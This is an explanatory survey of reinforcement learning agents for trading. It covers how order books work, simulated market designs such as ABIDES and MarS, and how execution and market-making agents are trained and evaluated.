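# Reinforcement learning agents trained in simulated markets: reward design, transfer to live trading, and degrees of autonomy

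## Order books, trading tasks and reinforcement learning: the background

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, takes actions, receives a numerical score, and adjusts its behaviour to raise its total score. In finance the agent sends buy and sell orders to a market, usually a simulated one during training, and the score measures how well it traded. Some agents only break up a large order that a fund manager has already decided on, while others choose what to buy and when. What an agent can learn depends on how an exchange turns orders into prices.

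### How a limit order book works

A limit order book is an exchange's list of unfilled buy and sell orders, ranked by price and then by time of arrival. More than half of financial markets use one to match buyers with sellers, according to *Limit order books* (Gould, Porter and colleagues, 2010).

A trader who sends an order states a quantity and, usually, the worst price they will accept. If the order can trade immediately against one already in the order book, it does, and the literature calls it a market order. Otherwise, it waits in the book as a limit order. The best bid is the highest price among the waiting buy orders, and the best ask is the lowest price among the waiting sell orders. The spread is the difference between these two prices, and the mid-price is their average.

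In an example from Gould and colleagues, the best bid is $1.50 and the best ask is $1.53, so the spread is three cents and the mid-price is $1.515. Buyers have orders waiting for two lots at $1.50, one at $1.49 and more at $1.48 (a lot is the smallest quantity that can be traded on the exchange). Each row below starts from this same book.

| Arriving order | What happens | Best bid | Best ask | Spread |
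|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buy 3 lots at $1.48 | Joins the queue at $1.48 | $1.50 | $1.53 | $0.03 |
| Buy 3 lots at $1.51 | Waits inside the spread as the new best bid | $1.51 | $1.53 | $0.02 |
| Buy 3 lots at $1.55 | Trades at once and uses up the offers at $1.53 | $1.50 | $1.54 | $0.04 |
| Sell 4 lots at $1.47 | Trades at once with buyers at three prices | $1.48 | $1.53 | $0.05 |
| Sell 4 lots at $1.50 | Sells 2 lots; the other 2 wait at $1.50 | $1.49 | $1.50 | $0.01 |

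Trades take place at the price of the waiting order. The seller in the fourth row therefore gets $1.50 for two lots, $1.49 for the third and $1.48 for the fourth, an average of $1.4925, although they would have accepted $1.47. This average is 2.25 cents below the mid-price. The spread is roughly what traders pay to trade immediately instead of waiting. The seller could have offered the four lots at $1.53 and waited, but a buyer might never have come.

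When orders have the same price, most exchanges fill the earliest first. *Reinforcement Learning for Optimized Trade Execution* (Nevmyvaka, Feng and Kearns, 2006) gives an example from a real order book for NVIDIA shares, in which a new order to buy 1,000 shares at $27.13 goes behind an earlier order for 109 shares at that price. A trader can get ahead of everyone in that queue by bidding slightly more.

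Traders can also cancel waiting orders at any time before the orders are filled, and they cancel most of them. Gould and colleagues collected studies in which between 70 and somewhat over 80 per cent of orders were cancelled, plus one study of currency trading in which more than 99.99 per cent were. Kearns and Nevmyvaka (2013), in *Machine Learning for Market Microstructure and High Frequency Trading*, estimated more than 90 per cent. These figures are over a decade old and come from different markets, so the exact percentages mean little. But when a program takes the visible book as its input, most of the orders it receives will be cancelled.

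Price impact is the change in price that a trader's own trading causes. It is temporary if it fades and permanent if it stays. According to Hendricks and Wilcox (2014), in *A reinforcement learning extension to the Almgren-Chriss framework for optimal trade execution*, temporary impact occurs when a large order uses up the waiting orders at the best prices and new orders then replace them. Permanent impact can occur when other participants notice how much someone is trading and adjust their own prices in anticipation. The four-lot sale above pushed the best bid from $1.50 to $1.48. That impact is temporary if buyers start bidding $1.50 again.

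Inventory is the amount of an asset that a trader holds at a given moment. It is negative when the trader has sold borrowed shares and must buy them back.

### Three tasks

Optimal execution is the task of buying or selling a given quantity within a given time at the lowest cost. A client or another program has already decided what to trade. The usual measure is implementation shortfall, the difference between the price at the time of that decision and the average price the trader got.

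In an example from Hendricks and Wilcox, a buyer wants 20,000 shares and the reference price is 99.50. Sellers in the book offer 3,000 shares at 100.00, 4,000 at 100.50, 5,000 at 102.30, 6,000 at 103.00 and 2,000 at 105.50. Buying them all at once would cost 2.64 per cent more than at the reference price (the shortfall). If the buyer takes 10,000 now and 10,000 in the next period, when cheaper offers are available, the shortfall is 1.01 per cent. Moving 2,000 shares from the first purchase to the second reduces it to 0.91 per cent. The calculation assumes that the first purchase has only a temporary impact, meaning that it does not make later sellers raise their prices.

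Waiting is also risky, because the price may move against the trader before the order is complete. The standard mathematical treatment, the Almgren–Chriss model, handles this trade-off by minimising *E* + *λV*, where *E* is the expected cost, *V* is the variance of the cost and *λ* is the trader's aversion to risk. The solution is a schedule fixed in advance, with more of the order traded early when the asset is more volatile or *λ* is larger.

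Market making means quoting prices to buy and to sell at the same time, to earn the difference between them. In the small book, a market maker who buys a share at $1.50 and sells it at $1.53 earns three cents. But buyers and sellers do not arrive in pairs. If only sellers come, the market maker's inventory grows, and a five-cent fall in the price loses more than the spread would have earned. Some of those sellers may also know something that the market maker does not. Fernández Vicente (2025), in *Market Making Strategies with Reinforcement Learning*, treats the task as having two conflicting goals: a high value of cash plus holdings at current prices, and a small inventory. Profit alone is a poor measure of success, because an agent can make money for a while by holding a large position. Market making was automated long before learning agents were used for it, and high-frequency firms had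 taken it over on most venues by the late 2000s, as Aldridge (2026) recounts in *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI*.

In directional trading, the agent tries to profit from price movements by choosing whether to hold an asset or bet against it. In portfolio trading, it also chooses how to divide money among many assets. *A Review of Reinforcement Learning in Financial Applications* (2024) covers work on portfolios alongside execution and market making. Success means return after trading costs, usually compared with the risk taken or with what simply holding the same assets would have earned. Unlike in execution, the agent has no set quantity to trade by a deadline, so there is no natural baseline like the price at the moment of decision, and a good result is harder to tell from luck.

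### One trading step

The execution study by Nevmyvaka and colleagues gives a simple illustration of the terms used in reinforcement learning. In one setting, the agent must sell 10,000 shares in two minutes and may revise its order every 30 seconds.

At each decision point the agent observes a **state**, which consists of the time left, the number of shares remaining (rounded to units of 2,500), and perhaps a few facts about the book, such as whether the spread is wide or narrow. It takes an **action**, which in this study is a single number, the price at which to offer all the remaining shares. A low price sells at once to waiting buyers, while a high one puts the order in the queue of sellers. Thirty seconds later the agent receives a **reward** based on the cash from whatever sold, and observes the **next state**, with less time and usually fewer shares. After two minutes, the simulator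 sells any unsold shares at whatever price buyers are offering. This ends the **episode**, one complete run of the task, and another begins.

The score has to run over the whole episode, as an invented example shows. Suppose the mid-price at the start was $27.20, and 5,000 shares remain with 30 seconds to go. The agent offers them at $27.22 and sells half, gaining $50 over the mid-price benchmark. When time runs out, the other 2,500 go in the forced sale at an average of $27.12, a loss of $200. Selling all 5,000 immediately at an average of $27.18 would have lost $100 instead of $150, although the first reward would have been lower. The agent trains to maximise the total of its rewards, often with later ones discounted a little, so it can learn to accept the smaller loss early.

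An agent's **policy** is the rule that maps what it observes to what it does. Training begins with a poor policy and improves it by trial. This requires **exploration**, which means trying actions that do not currently look best, because the agent would otherwise never find out that one of them is better. A description of the state always leaves things out. Nevmyvaka and colleagues did not claim that theirs captured a whole market, and they proposed to judge the simplification by the results. Their agent learned sensible policies. It priced aggressively when it had many shares left and little time, and held out for a better price when it had few shares and plenty of time. The exact prices differed from stock to stock.

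### Acting on the market instead of forecasting it

A more familiar way to use machine learning in trading is to train a model to forecast the price and then apply a fixed rule written by a person, such as buying whenever the forecast rise exceeds some threshold. In reinforcement learning, as Kearns and Nevmyvaka put it, the program learns directly how to act.

Kearns and Nevmyvaka found that the state of the order book modestly predicts short-term movements of the mid-price. But nobody can reliably trade at the mid-price, and profit was hard to achieve once they counted the cost of crossing the spread. A forecasting model still gets full credit for such a prediction, while an agent whose reward includes trading costs does not.

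Nevmyvaka and colleagues tested which facts about the order book were worth adding to the agent's state. Adding the spread lowered trading costs by 7.97 per cent. Adding the imbalance between the quantities at the best bid and the best ask lowered them by only 0.13 per cent, even though the imbalance clearly predicted what a trade would cost. It helped so little because the best action was the same whatever the imbalance.

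I would not make the line sharper than it is.

An agent's state can include a forecast. Fernández Vicente describes a market-making agent that observes standard trend indicators for this purpose. Kearns and Nevmyvaka expected a mixture of learning and hand-tuning to work best in practice.

### Why agents train in simulation

Exploration on a live exchange is expensive because an untrained agent is expected to trade badly, and its bad trades lose real money.

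Live data also arrive slowly. Nevmyvaka and colleagues divided a year of records into about 45,000 two-minute episodes, and their algorithm went through the full year once for every combination of decision point, inventory level and price. With eight decision points and eight inventory levels, it made 64 passes for each price the agent could choose. A live market would have allowed only one attempt per episode, with no chance to test a different price under the same conditions. Fernández Vicente adds that a simulator can run faster than real time and create extreme conditions that rarely occur.

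Experiments in a live market also affect other traders. A trial order takes an offer that somebody else wanted, or moves the price at which they trade. Gould and colleagues report that the flow of new orders depends on the current book and on recent orders, so the effects of a random experiment would spread to traders who never agreed to it.

Fernández Vicente warns that a policy that does well in a simulator can do worse in a real market if the two differ. How they differ depends on whether the simulator replays recorded data or generates new trading activity.

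### From tables to neural networks

Researchers have applied reinforcement learning to trading since the late 1990s, and Chan and Shelton's early market-making agents worked in a very simple simulated market. In 2006, Nevmyvaka and colleagues applied the method to real order-book data, using a year and a half of NASDAQ records for three stocks. Their agents cut trading costs by 50 per cent or more compared with the best strategy of placing one order and leaving it until time ran out. That baseline is weak by professional standards, and the test took place in a simulator built on historical records. Hendricks and Wilcox used a harder baseline in 2014, an Almgren–Chriss schedule for South African shares. Their agent traded more or less than the schedule prescribed, depending on the spread and the volume on offer. It reduced the shortfall by 4.8 per cent on average and by 10.3 per cent in the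 best setting, but costs varied more, with an average standard deviation of 0.22 per cent against 0.14, and the test assumed that the agent's trades had no lasting impact. Both studies stored what the agent had learned in a table with one entry for each combination of state and action, so the designer had to describe the market in a few coarse categories. *Market Making via Reinforcement Learning* (2018), by Spooner and colleagues, still used a related method, but with a much more realistic simulated book. Deep reinforcement learning, which Fernández Vicente's market makers use, replaces the table with a neural network that can take in continuous quantities and estimate values for states not seen before. The resulting policies are harder to inspect, and Fernández Vicente lists this loss of explainability as a drawback of using a network. Nevmyvaka and colleagues could plot their policy as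 a surface over time and shares remaining.

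## How a simulated market is built

When a learning agent sends an order, a simulated market calculates the price at which the order trades and then generates the market that the agent observes next. The first step is mostly bookkeeping. The four main designs differ in how they handle the second step, and a single order is enough to illustrate the differences.

Suppose an agent wants to buy 5,000 shares at once. Sellers offer 1,000 at 100.01, 2,000 at 100.02 and 4,000 at 100.03. The best bid is 100.00, so the mid-price is 100.005. The agent buys all the shares at the two lower prices and 2,000 at 100.03. It pays 100.022 on average, which is 1.7 cents a share above the mid-price, or $85 in total. This leaves 2,000 shares on offer at 100.03 and widens the spread from one cent to three. The simulator determines whether sellers then return at 100.01 or the price has risen permanently.

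### Historical replay

Historical replay plays back recorded market data, which do not react to the agent. Zimmer and Costa (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning-Based Market Making as a Stochastic Control*, reviewed recent research on market making and found that most of it used historical data.

The simplest version stores snapshots of the order book. The simulator fills the agent's order from the current snapshot and then loads the next one. If the next snapshot also shows 1,000 shares on offer at 100.01, the agent can buy them a second time. Its trades have no permanent impact, and their temporary impact disappears when the next snapshot loads. If the recorded offers stayed the same, an agent that split its purchase into five orders of 1,000 could pay 100.01 for every share and appear to save $60.

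A more careful version stores every order and sends them all through a matching engine, the part of an exchange that pairs buyers with sellers. Karpe, Fang and colleagues (2020) did this in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in a Realistic Limit Order Book Market Simulation*, using NASDAQ records for five stocks from early 2003. One program resent all the recorded orders, while a learning agent, six trend-following traders and one trader with a fixed schedule sent their own orders to the same simulated exchange. The learning agent traded every 30 seconds from 10:00 to 15:30. It trained on nine days of data and was tested on the next nine. In some scenarios it ended up trading equal amounts at equal intervals, a standard schedule called TWAP (time-weighted average price).

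In this version the agent's purchase does remove shares from the book. Suppose the agent has bought the shares offered at 100.01, and the next recorded order, a market order for 1,000 shares that originally traded at that price, now trades at 100.03. The person who sent it had seen offers at 100.01 and might have held back on seeing 100.03. The recorded sellers also don't raise their prices after noticing a large buyer. Yao, Li and colleagues (2024) point out in *Reinforcement Learning in Agent-Based Market Simulation* that a replay has a single predetermined price path, so prices may diverge slightly from it but come back to the real history. This matters a good deal for an agent that keeps emptying the best price levels, though hardly at all for one that buys 100 shares at a time.

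### A price equation with an impact term

A simulator can also do without recorded orders and calculate prices from a formula. The standard formula is the one behind the Almgren–Chriss model. It divides the trading time into periods of length *τ*. If the agent buys *n*ₖ shares in period *k*, the mid-price *S* moves according to

*S*ₖ = *S*ₖ₋₁ + *σ*√*τ* *ξ*ₖ + *γn*ₖ

and the average price *P* that the agent pays is

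*P*ₖ = *S*ₖ₋₁ + *ε* + *ηn*ₖ/*τ*

Here *σ* is the volatility of the price and *ξ*ₖ is a random number with mean zero and variance one. The permanent impact, *γn*ₖ, becomes part of the mid-price, so the agent pays it again on every later purchase. The temporary impact, *ηn*ₖ/*τ*, grows with trading speed and affects only the current purchase. The constant *ε* covers fixed costs such as half the spread. For a seller, the impact and cost terms are subtracted. This is the linear form of the model, and in other versions impact is nonlinear.

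The formula can be applied to the 5,000 shares with *τ* = 1, *ε* = 0.005, *η* = 0.0000024 and *γ* = 0.000001, which are invented values chosen to give the same average price as the book. The agent pays an average of 100.005 + 0.005 + 0.012 = 100.022 per share. The next period starts from a mid-price of 100.010, which is half a cent higher, plus or minus a random movement.

If the agent buys 2,500 shares in each of two periods instead, the temporary impact falls to 0.6 cents a share. The permanent impact of the first purchase adds a quarter of a cent a share to the second. The expected cost above the original mid-price falls from $85 to $61.25, but the agent is exposed to one more random price movement. An agent trained on this equation learns to balance the expected cost against that risk.

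The agent cannot learn much about the order book because this simulation doesn't have one. Under the formula, the agent can buy 20,000 shares at 100.058 even though sellers in the example offer only 7,000. It never waits in a queue or sees the spread change, but each step takes only a few arithmetic operations. Zimmer and Costa say that stochastic models in general take fewer resources and less time to train on, but may miss some of the complexity of real markets.

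Zimmer and Costa built a more elaborate simulator in which equations generate orders for an actual book. The orders arrive in bursts. At time *t* their arrival rate is

*λ*(*t*) = *μ* + Σ *αe*^(−*β*(*t* − *t*ᵢ))

where *μ* is a base rate and the sum runs over all earlier arrivals *t*ᵢ. Each arrival raises the rate by *α*, and the increase fades at speed *β*. Mathematicians call this a Hawkes process. Other equations make the volatility, the spread and the direction of the price vary over time. The agent's orders go into the same book, so buying the 5,000 shares moves the mid-price from 100.005 to 100.015 immediately, and the equations then supply the next orders. The designer can create a falling market or a wide spread by changing a few parameters, without having to find a day on which it happened.

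### ABIDES, a market of programmed traders

An agent-based simulator contains many programmed traders, which send orders to a simulated exchange and can react to one another. Much of the research uses ABIDES, an open-source program that Byrd, Hybinette and Balch (2019) designed to run tens of thousands of traders at once.

ABIDES is a discrete event simulation, so its clock jumps from one event to the next. A central program called the kernel keeps a queue of messages in order of delivery time, measured in nanoseconds. It delivers the earliest message, lets the recipient respond, and adds any new messages to the queue. A trader can also schedule a wakeup for a certain time.

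The exchange is one of the agents and has no special privileges. Traders can learn about its order book only by sending it a message and waiting for the reply. They can ask for the last trade price or the best few prices on each side, and they can place or cancel an order. Byrd and colleagues modelled these messages on two NASDAQ protocols: OUCH, which traders use to submit orders, and ITCH, which NASDAQ uses to publish market data. The exchange agent ranks waiting orders as a real exchange does.

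Every message takes time to arrive. The kernel stores a delay for each pair of agents, along with random noise, so a researcher can place one trader next to the exchange and another far away. It also stores a computation delay for each trader, so a program that takes longer to calculate its order sends it later. In the example, suppose the agent needs a millisecond to decide and half a millisecond to reach the exchange. If a faster trader buys the 1,000 shares at 100.01 in that time, the agent has to buy 3,000 at 100.03 and pays an average of 100.026 across the whole order. Byrd and colleagues argue that ABIDES needs no separate formula for this kind of loss.

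If the agent's order arrives first, the exchange reports each fill to the agent separately and records the average fill price, 100.022, as the last trade price. The other traders, called background agents, determine what happens next.

A zero-intelligence trader sends random orders around a central estimate of the share's value. Its orders refill the book but do not respond to the purchase. A value trader has its own noisy estimate of what the share is worth. If that estimate is 100.00 and the last trade was at 100.022, it has a reason to sell, which pushes the price back down. A momentum trader follows the recent trend. The sample program by Byrd and colleagues checks the last price every minute, fits a straight line through recent prices, and buys if the line slopes up or sells if it slopes down. An order-book-imbalance trader compares the quantities waiting on the two sides. The purchase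 has cut the shares on offer from 7,000 to 2,000, so this trader may buy if its rule treats a shortage of sellers as a sign that the price will rise.

The price rise caused by a purchase can therefore fade in a market full of value traders but grow into a rally in one full of momentum traders. The designer's choice of trader mix largely determines the price impact.

Byrd and colleagues tried to tie their simulated market to real trading days by giving 100 background agents noisy observations of historical trade prices. Each time an agent was activated, it cancelled its unfilled orders, retrieved the last simulated price and updated its price estimate with a new observation. It then placed an order to buy if its estimate was above the simulated price, or to sell if it was below. This kept the simulated price near the historical one while allowing it to move.

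They then added a trader that placed a single large buy order at 10:00 on 30 September 2008. Larger orders moved the price further, and the effect lasted well beyond the trade, although the background agents kept pulling the price back towards its historical path. As the order grew from 0.3 to 1.9 times the shares on offer near the spread, the buyer's average profit rose from $2,633 to $12,502, while its profit per share fell from $2.14 to $1.60. The buyer profited because its order had raised the price. ABIDES values holdings at the market price at the end of the day, so the buyer may not have been able to sell its shares for that much.

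ABIDES also lets a researcher run the same day twice, once with the 5,000-share purchase and once without it, which is impossible on a real exchange. Each trader has its own random number generator, so an extra random choice by the buyer does not change the random numbers the other traders receive. Any difference between the two runs is therefore caused by the purchase.

### Training an agent inside ABIDES

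The original ABIDES was awkward for reinforcement learning. A simulation ran from start to finish without stopping and returned its results at the end. Researchers had to write the learning agent into the simulator itself, which required detailed knowledge of how it worked and made standard reinforcement learning software hard to use.

*ABIDES-Gym* (Amrouni, Moulin and colleagues, 2021) solves this by making the kernel interruptible. It adds a placeholder trader to the market. Whenever the placeholder wakes, it makes the kernel pause and pass the placeholder's market data to the learning program, which runs outside the simulator and chooses an action. The kernel then resumes, carries out that action first, and runs the rest of the market until the placeholder wakes again.

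A learning algorithm controls the simulation with only two commands from OpenAI Gym, a widely used interface. The command *reset* starts a new simulated day and returns the first state. The command *step* accepts an action and returns the next state, the reward and whether the episode is over. Any learning algorithm written for Gym can therefore train in ABIDES without changes to the simulator.

Amrouni and colleagues supplied two ready-made tasks. In one, an investor starts the day with cash and decides every minute whether to buy 100 shares, sell 100 or do nothing. The agent's state includes its holdings, the spread, the imbalance of the order book and recent price changes. In the other, an agent has four hours to buy 20,000 shares. Every ten seconds it may send a market order for 50 shares, send a limit order for 50 at the best bid, or do nothing. It has 1,440 decision points and needs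 400 filled orders, so it can wait most of the time.

These defaults also prevent the agent from sending the 5,000-share order from the example. It has to split the purchase into a hundred orders of 50, so it has little chance to learn how a single large purchase affects the order book.

### Markets made of learning agents

The background traders in ABIDES usually follow fixed rules, so a momentum trader that repeatedly loses money to the learning agent keeps trading the same way. Some researchers have replaced these traders with ones that also learn, and others, according to Zimmer and Costa, train simulated traders on recorded market messages.

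In *Towards a fully RL-based Market Simulator* (2021), Ardon, Vadori and colleagues trained two groups of agents at the same time, one providing quotes and the other trading against them. The agents in each group shared one policy that could produce a range of behaviour. The market still included a replay of quotes from a particular day. In *Order book regulatory impact on stock market quality* (2023), each trader learned how much to rely on a share's underlying value and how much on past price trends. After the traders had learned for 1,000 time steps, the simulator reset their wealth and the main experiment began.

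Yao and colleagues at the Stevens Institute of Technology adapted the market of Ardon and colleagues but removed the replayed quotes, which would have pulled prices back toward those of a recorded day. They also gave each agent its own policy, because a shared policy made the agents behave too much alike. Their market had four market makers and ten traders that sent market orders. Each market maker's reward combined trading profit with a target for its share of the quantity on offer, while the traders had targets for how often to buy and sell.

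One study compared three groups of reinforcement learning agents to test whether they should keep learning during the simulation. All three groups started from the same random settings. The first had no training, the second trained for ten hours and then stopped, and the third trained for ten hours and kept learning throughout a further ten-hour run. The study repeated this comparison with ten sets of random settings.

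In each market, a seller sold 30,000 shares a second for five seconds, then waited 400 seconds, and ran this cycle 88 times. When the agents were untrained, the price fell and stayed down. It returned to its old level when the agents had stopped learning, but recovered only partly when they were still learning. This partial recovery is the combination of temporary and permanent impact that Almgren and Chriss describe.

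When Yao and colleagues gave the market makers an unbalanced order book, those that had continued learning set their quotes further apart and lower, while the others changed theirs less. In a second experiment, the other traders gradually switched between selling and buying, and the market makers that kept learning moved their quotes in the direction of the price.

The flash-sale result is plausible but does not show how large the impact should be, because Yao and colleagues compared the shape of the price path with a textbook description and did not compare its size with real sales. The agents that kept learning also had dozens of identical sales to learn from, at regular intervals. If the same pattern holds for purchases, market makers with frozen policies would refill the offers near 100.01 after the agent buys its 5,000 shares, while market makers that had learned to expect more buying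 would quote higher prices and a wider spread.

Training an agent in such a market is difficult because the market keeps changing. A policy that worked in the first hour can fail in the fifth because the other participants have adapted to it. This also makes it hard to fit the simulated market to real data, a problem Yao and colleagues left for later work.

### Models that generate the next order

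A model can be trained on an exchange's records to predict the next order, just as a language model is trained on text to predict the next word. *MarS* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulator built on this idea at Microsoft Research Asia.

MarS has two main neural networks, an order model and an order-batch model. The order model treats each order as a single unit, or token, which records whether the order is to buy, sell or cancel, its price, its quantity, the time since the previous order, and the state of the order book at ten price levels on each side. The model uses a sequence of tokens to assign a probability to every possible next order, and the simulator draws one at random according to those probabilities. The order-batch model turns each minute of orders into an image, where brighter pixels represent more orders of the same type, price and size, and predicts the next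 minute's image. A third component adjusts the individual orders to fit that prediction.

A simulated clearing house matches the generated orders with the agent's. When the agent buys its 5,000 shares, the clearing house fills the order at 100.022 and updates the book. The purchase and the emptier book then become part of the order model's input. The model may generate a new offer at 100.02, another buy order or a cancellation at 100.03, with probabilities learned from what followed similar situations in the data. The purchase is also part of the input for the next minute's image, so it can affect the market beyond the next few orders.

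Each run produces one possible future, so running the model many times from the same starting point gives a range. Li and colleagues used 128 runs when they tested MarS as a forecasting tool. The estimated price impact of the purchase would be the average difference in price between runs with and without it.

To check the impact, Li and colleagues put agents with a TWAP strategy into MarS and compared the resulting prices with the historical ones. The gap followed the square-root law, a widely used rule that the price change is proportional to *σ*√(*Q*/*V*), where *σ* is volatility, *Q* is the quantity the agent trades and *V* is the total volume in the market. Under this rule, buying four times as much doubles the impact instead of quadrupling it, as the linear equation above would. The result is encouraging because the square-root formula is not built into MarS.

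The networks need a lot of data. Li and colleagues trained order models with up to 1.02 billion parameters on 32 billion tokens, and order-batch models with up to 3 billion parameters on 10 billion tokens. The models' predictions improved with more data and larger model sizes.

A user can also steer MarS by describing a scenario or supplying a price path to follow, but this steering conflicts with letting the market react to an agent's trades. When the simulator followed a historical price path, the correlation between simulated and real prices was 0.47 without an agent and 0.33 with one trading.

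Li and colleagues trained an execution agent in MarS to buy a large quantity within five minutes. At first it did 6 basis points worse than the best TWAP strategy (a basis point is a hundredth of a per cent), but it ended between 2 and 6 basis points better. On the $500,000 purchase in the example, it went from costing about $300 more than that strategy to costing $100 to $300 less. These results come from the simulator the agent trained in, so they measure how well it learned MarS.

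Other models use the same approach. *MarketGPT* (Wheeler and Varner, 2024) uses a generative model to supply the orders in a discrete event simulator. The model continued to produce realistic order flow after the real orders it had started from had dropped out of its input. *M3* (2026) presents a model that represents both orders and book states as tokens and sends the orders it generates through a matching engine. Its uses include estimating the impact of large orders and testing what happens when few traders are willing to buy or sell. The model still lacks rich information about other assets and is limited by the length of its input.

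All of these models learn from orders that real traders had reasons to send. A large purchase in the records may come from someone who knows good news and will keep buying. The agent being trained may have no such reason for its purchase, but the model receives the same token in both cases, so it may generate a price rise that the order alone would not have caused.

### The four designs compared

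| Design | Reaction to the agent | Data needed | Speed | What the designer must assume |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Historical replay | Other traders never react, though a matching engine can remove the shares the agent buys | Recorded orders or book snapshots for every day of training | Fast with snapshots, slower when a matching engine processes every order | Other traders would have sent the same orders anyway |
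| Price equation | The price moves by a fixed formula | Enough to estimate a few parameters | Fastest | Impact follows the chosen formula, with stable parameters |
| Agent-based simulation | Traders respond according to their rules or learned policies | None to run it, but real data to set the mix of traders and check the result | ABIDES usually runs faster than real time; the Stevens market took 20 hours per simulation | The simulated traders resemble those in the real market |
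| Generative order model | The agent's order changes the probabilities of the next orders | Billions of recorded orders for a model like MarS | Slow, because a large neural network runs for each order | What followed similar orders in the data would also follow the agent's |

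## How an agent is trained, step by step

In *Optimal Execution with Reinforcement Learning in a Multi-Agent Market Simulator*, Hafsi and Vittori (2024) trained an agent in ABIDES to buy 20,000 shares within 30 minutes. They describe the setup in enough detail for readers to follow the agent from its first random orders to its test results.

### The task

The simulated market contained 1,000 noise traders, which sent random orders, 102 value traders, 12 momentum traders, and market makers that updated their quotes every second. The learning agent also made a decision every second, so it made 1,800 decisions in each 30-minute episode.

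The agent observed the fraction of the order still to buy, the fraction of time left, the best bid, the best ask, and the imbalance between buy and sell orders over up to five price levels. It could do nothing or send a market order for 20, 40, 60 or 80 shares. Finishing on time requires buying about 11 shares a second on average, so an agent that sends only the smallest order would do nothing in almost half of the seconds. Sending the largest order every second would complete the purchase in just over four minutes.

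The reward for each purchase was the starting price minus the price paid, multiplied by the number of shares. Hafsi and Vittori subtracted a penalty for using up the sell orders in the book, and another 5 for each share not bought by the end. The reward was zero once the order was complete, and most rewards before then were negative, so the agent had a reason to finish early.

### Learning what an action is worth

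Q-learning estimates the value of each action in each state. This value, *Q*(*s*, *a*), is the total reward the agent can expect if it takes action *a* in state *s* and acts as well as it can afterwards. After every step, the algorithm corrects the estimate:

new *Q*(*s*, *a*) = *Q*(*s*, *a*) + *α* [*r* + *γ* max *Q*(*s*′, *a*′) − *Q*(*s*, *a*)]

Here *r* is the reward just received, and max *Q*(*s*′, *a*′) is the value of the best action in the next state. The discount factor *γ* reduces the weight of later rewards, and the learning rate *α* sets the size of the correction.

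Suppose the current estimate for buying 40 shares in some state is 2. The agent buys them, receives a reward of 1, and reaches a state where the best action has a value of 5. With a discount factor of 0.9, the value based on this experience is 1 + 0.9 × 5 = 5.5, which is 3.5 above the old estimate. With a learning rate of 0.1, the estimate moves a tenth of the way, to 2 + 0.1 × 3.5 = 2.35. The correction is small because the good result may have been luck.

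Most of this correction came from the value of the next state. This is how a reward at the end of an episode influences earlier decisions. It first changes the value of the last decision, then of the one before, and so on over many episodes. *Reinforcement Learning in Simulated Financial Markets* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2025), a class project at MIT, relied entirely on this process because its trader received no reward until the episode ended. The project made the algorithm revisit the final steps more often to stabilise training.

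The discount factor matters a lot in a long episode. Hafsi and Vittori used 0.9999, so at the start of the half-hour episode, a penalty at the end still counts for 84 per cent of its full size. With a factor of 0.9, a penalty one minute away would count for less than 0.2 per cent.

### From a table to a deep Q-network

A table like the one Nevmyvaka and colleagues used would be very large for the ABIDES task. The 1,001 possible amounts left to buy and 1,800 seconds make 1.8 million combinations, even without any order book data.

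A deep Q-network (DQN) is a neural network that takes the state as input and outputs one estimate per action. Hafsi and Vittori used a small one, with layers of 50 and 20 units. In the example above, training would adjust the network's weights to move its estimate from 2 towards 5.5. Adjusting the weights also changes the estimates for similar states.

One pass through the training loop goes as follows:

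1. The agent observes the market and chooses the action with the highest estimate, or sometimes a random one.
2. ABIDES carries out the order and runs the market for one second.
3. The agent receives its reward and observes the next state.
4. The algorithm stores the state, action, reward and next state in a memory.
5. It draws a random batch of past steps from the memory and adjusts the network to reduce its errors on them.

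Training uses random batches because consecutive seconds in a market are very similar. A network trained on them in order would keep fitting itself to the most recent trading.

At first the agent chose every action at random. Hafsi and Vittori reduced the share of random actions to 2 per cent over the first 10,000 steps. They lowered the learning rate to zero over 90,000 steps, which equals 50 simulated half-hours if every episode ran its full length.

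### What the execution agent achieved

Hafsi and Vittori compared the trained agent with three baselines. TWAP bought at an even pace with market orders. A "passive" policy did nothing 60 per cent of the time and otherwise picked one of the four order sizes at random. A "random" policy also mixed waiting with orders of random size. Hafsi and Vittori divided the shortfall by the size of the order and set the sign so that higher numbers are better.

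| Strategy | Average result | Variance | Share of the 30 minutes used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained agent | 0.0002 | 0.0011 | 63% |
| Passive | −0.0106 | 0.0030 | 77% |
| Random | −0.0160 | 0.0010 | 58% |
| TWAP | −0.0321 | 0.0014 | 99.8% |

The agent bought at almost exactly the starting price. It bought heavily at first, then slowed down, and tended to trade when the spread was narrow.

The baselines were weak, though. In this market, TWAP did worse than buying at random. Hafsi and Vittori also created four other markets by changing the number of noise or momentum traders, and the agent's lead was statistically significant in eight of the twelve comparisons in those markets. They report no such test for the standard market. Assuming 50 runs per strategy, their formula and the figures in the table give the agent a statistically significant lead over TWAP and the random policy, but not over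 the passive one (*t* = 1.2, threshold 1.66). Their claim that the agent had the lowest variance is also slightly wrong, since the random policy's was lower.

### Learning the policy directly

A DQN compares all the available actions, so it needs a short list of them. Policy-gradient methods train a network that outputs the policy itself, usually as a probability for each action. If an action turns out better than expected, training makes it more likely in that state. A second network, the critic, estimates the expected result, and the difference between the actual result and this estimate is called the advantage.

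One lucky batch of episodes can push such a policy a long way in a bad direction, and the damaged policy then collects the next batch of data. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) limits the size of each change. It maximises the average of

min(*ρA*, clip(*ρ*, 1 − *ε*, 1 + *ε*) *A*)

where *A* is the advantage and *ρ* is the new probability of the action divided by the old one. The clip function keeps *ρ* within the given range. Suppose the old policy chose an action 20 per cent of the time and *ε* is 0.25. If the action did well, raising its probability above 25 per cent brings no further gain in the objective. If it did badly, there is nothing to gain from going below 15 per cent. PPO discards its data after a few rounds of updates, whereas a DQN can reuse old steps for much longer.

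Zimmer and Costa used PPO, with this value of *ε*, to train a market maker in their equation-based simulator. Market conditions changed during the day, and the price had an average drift of −2 per cent a year. The agent chose how far from the mid-price to quote and how many shares to offer on each side. It trained for 10,000 simulated days with about one event per minute.

Across 100 test runs, the agent earned an annualised return of about 1.31 per cent. The benchmark, a formula by Avellaneda and Stoikov that gives the best quotes for a simpler market, earned 0.76 per cent. Holding the asset lost 0.56 per cent. The agent's Sortino ratio, which divides return by the variability of losses, was 0.75, compared with 0.43 for the formula.

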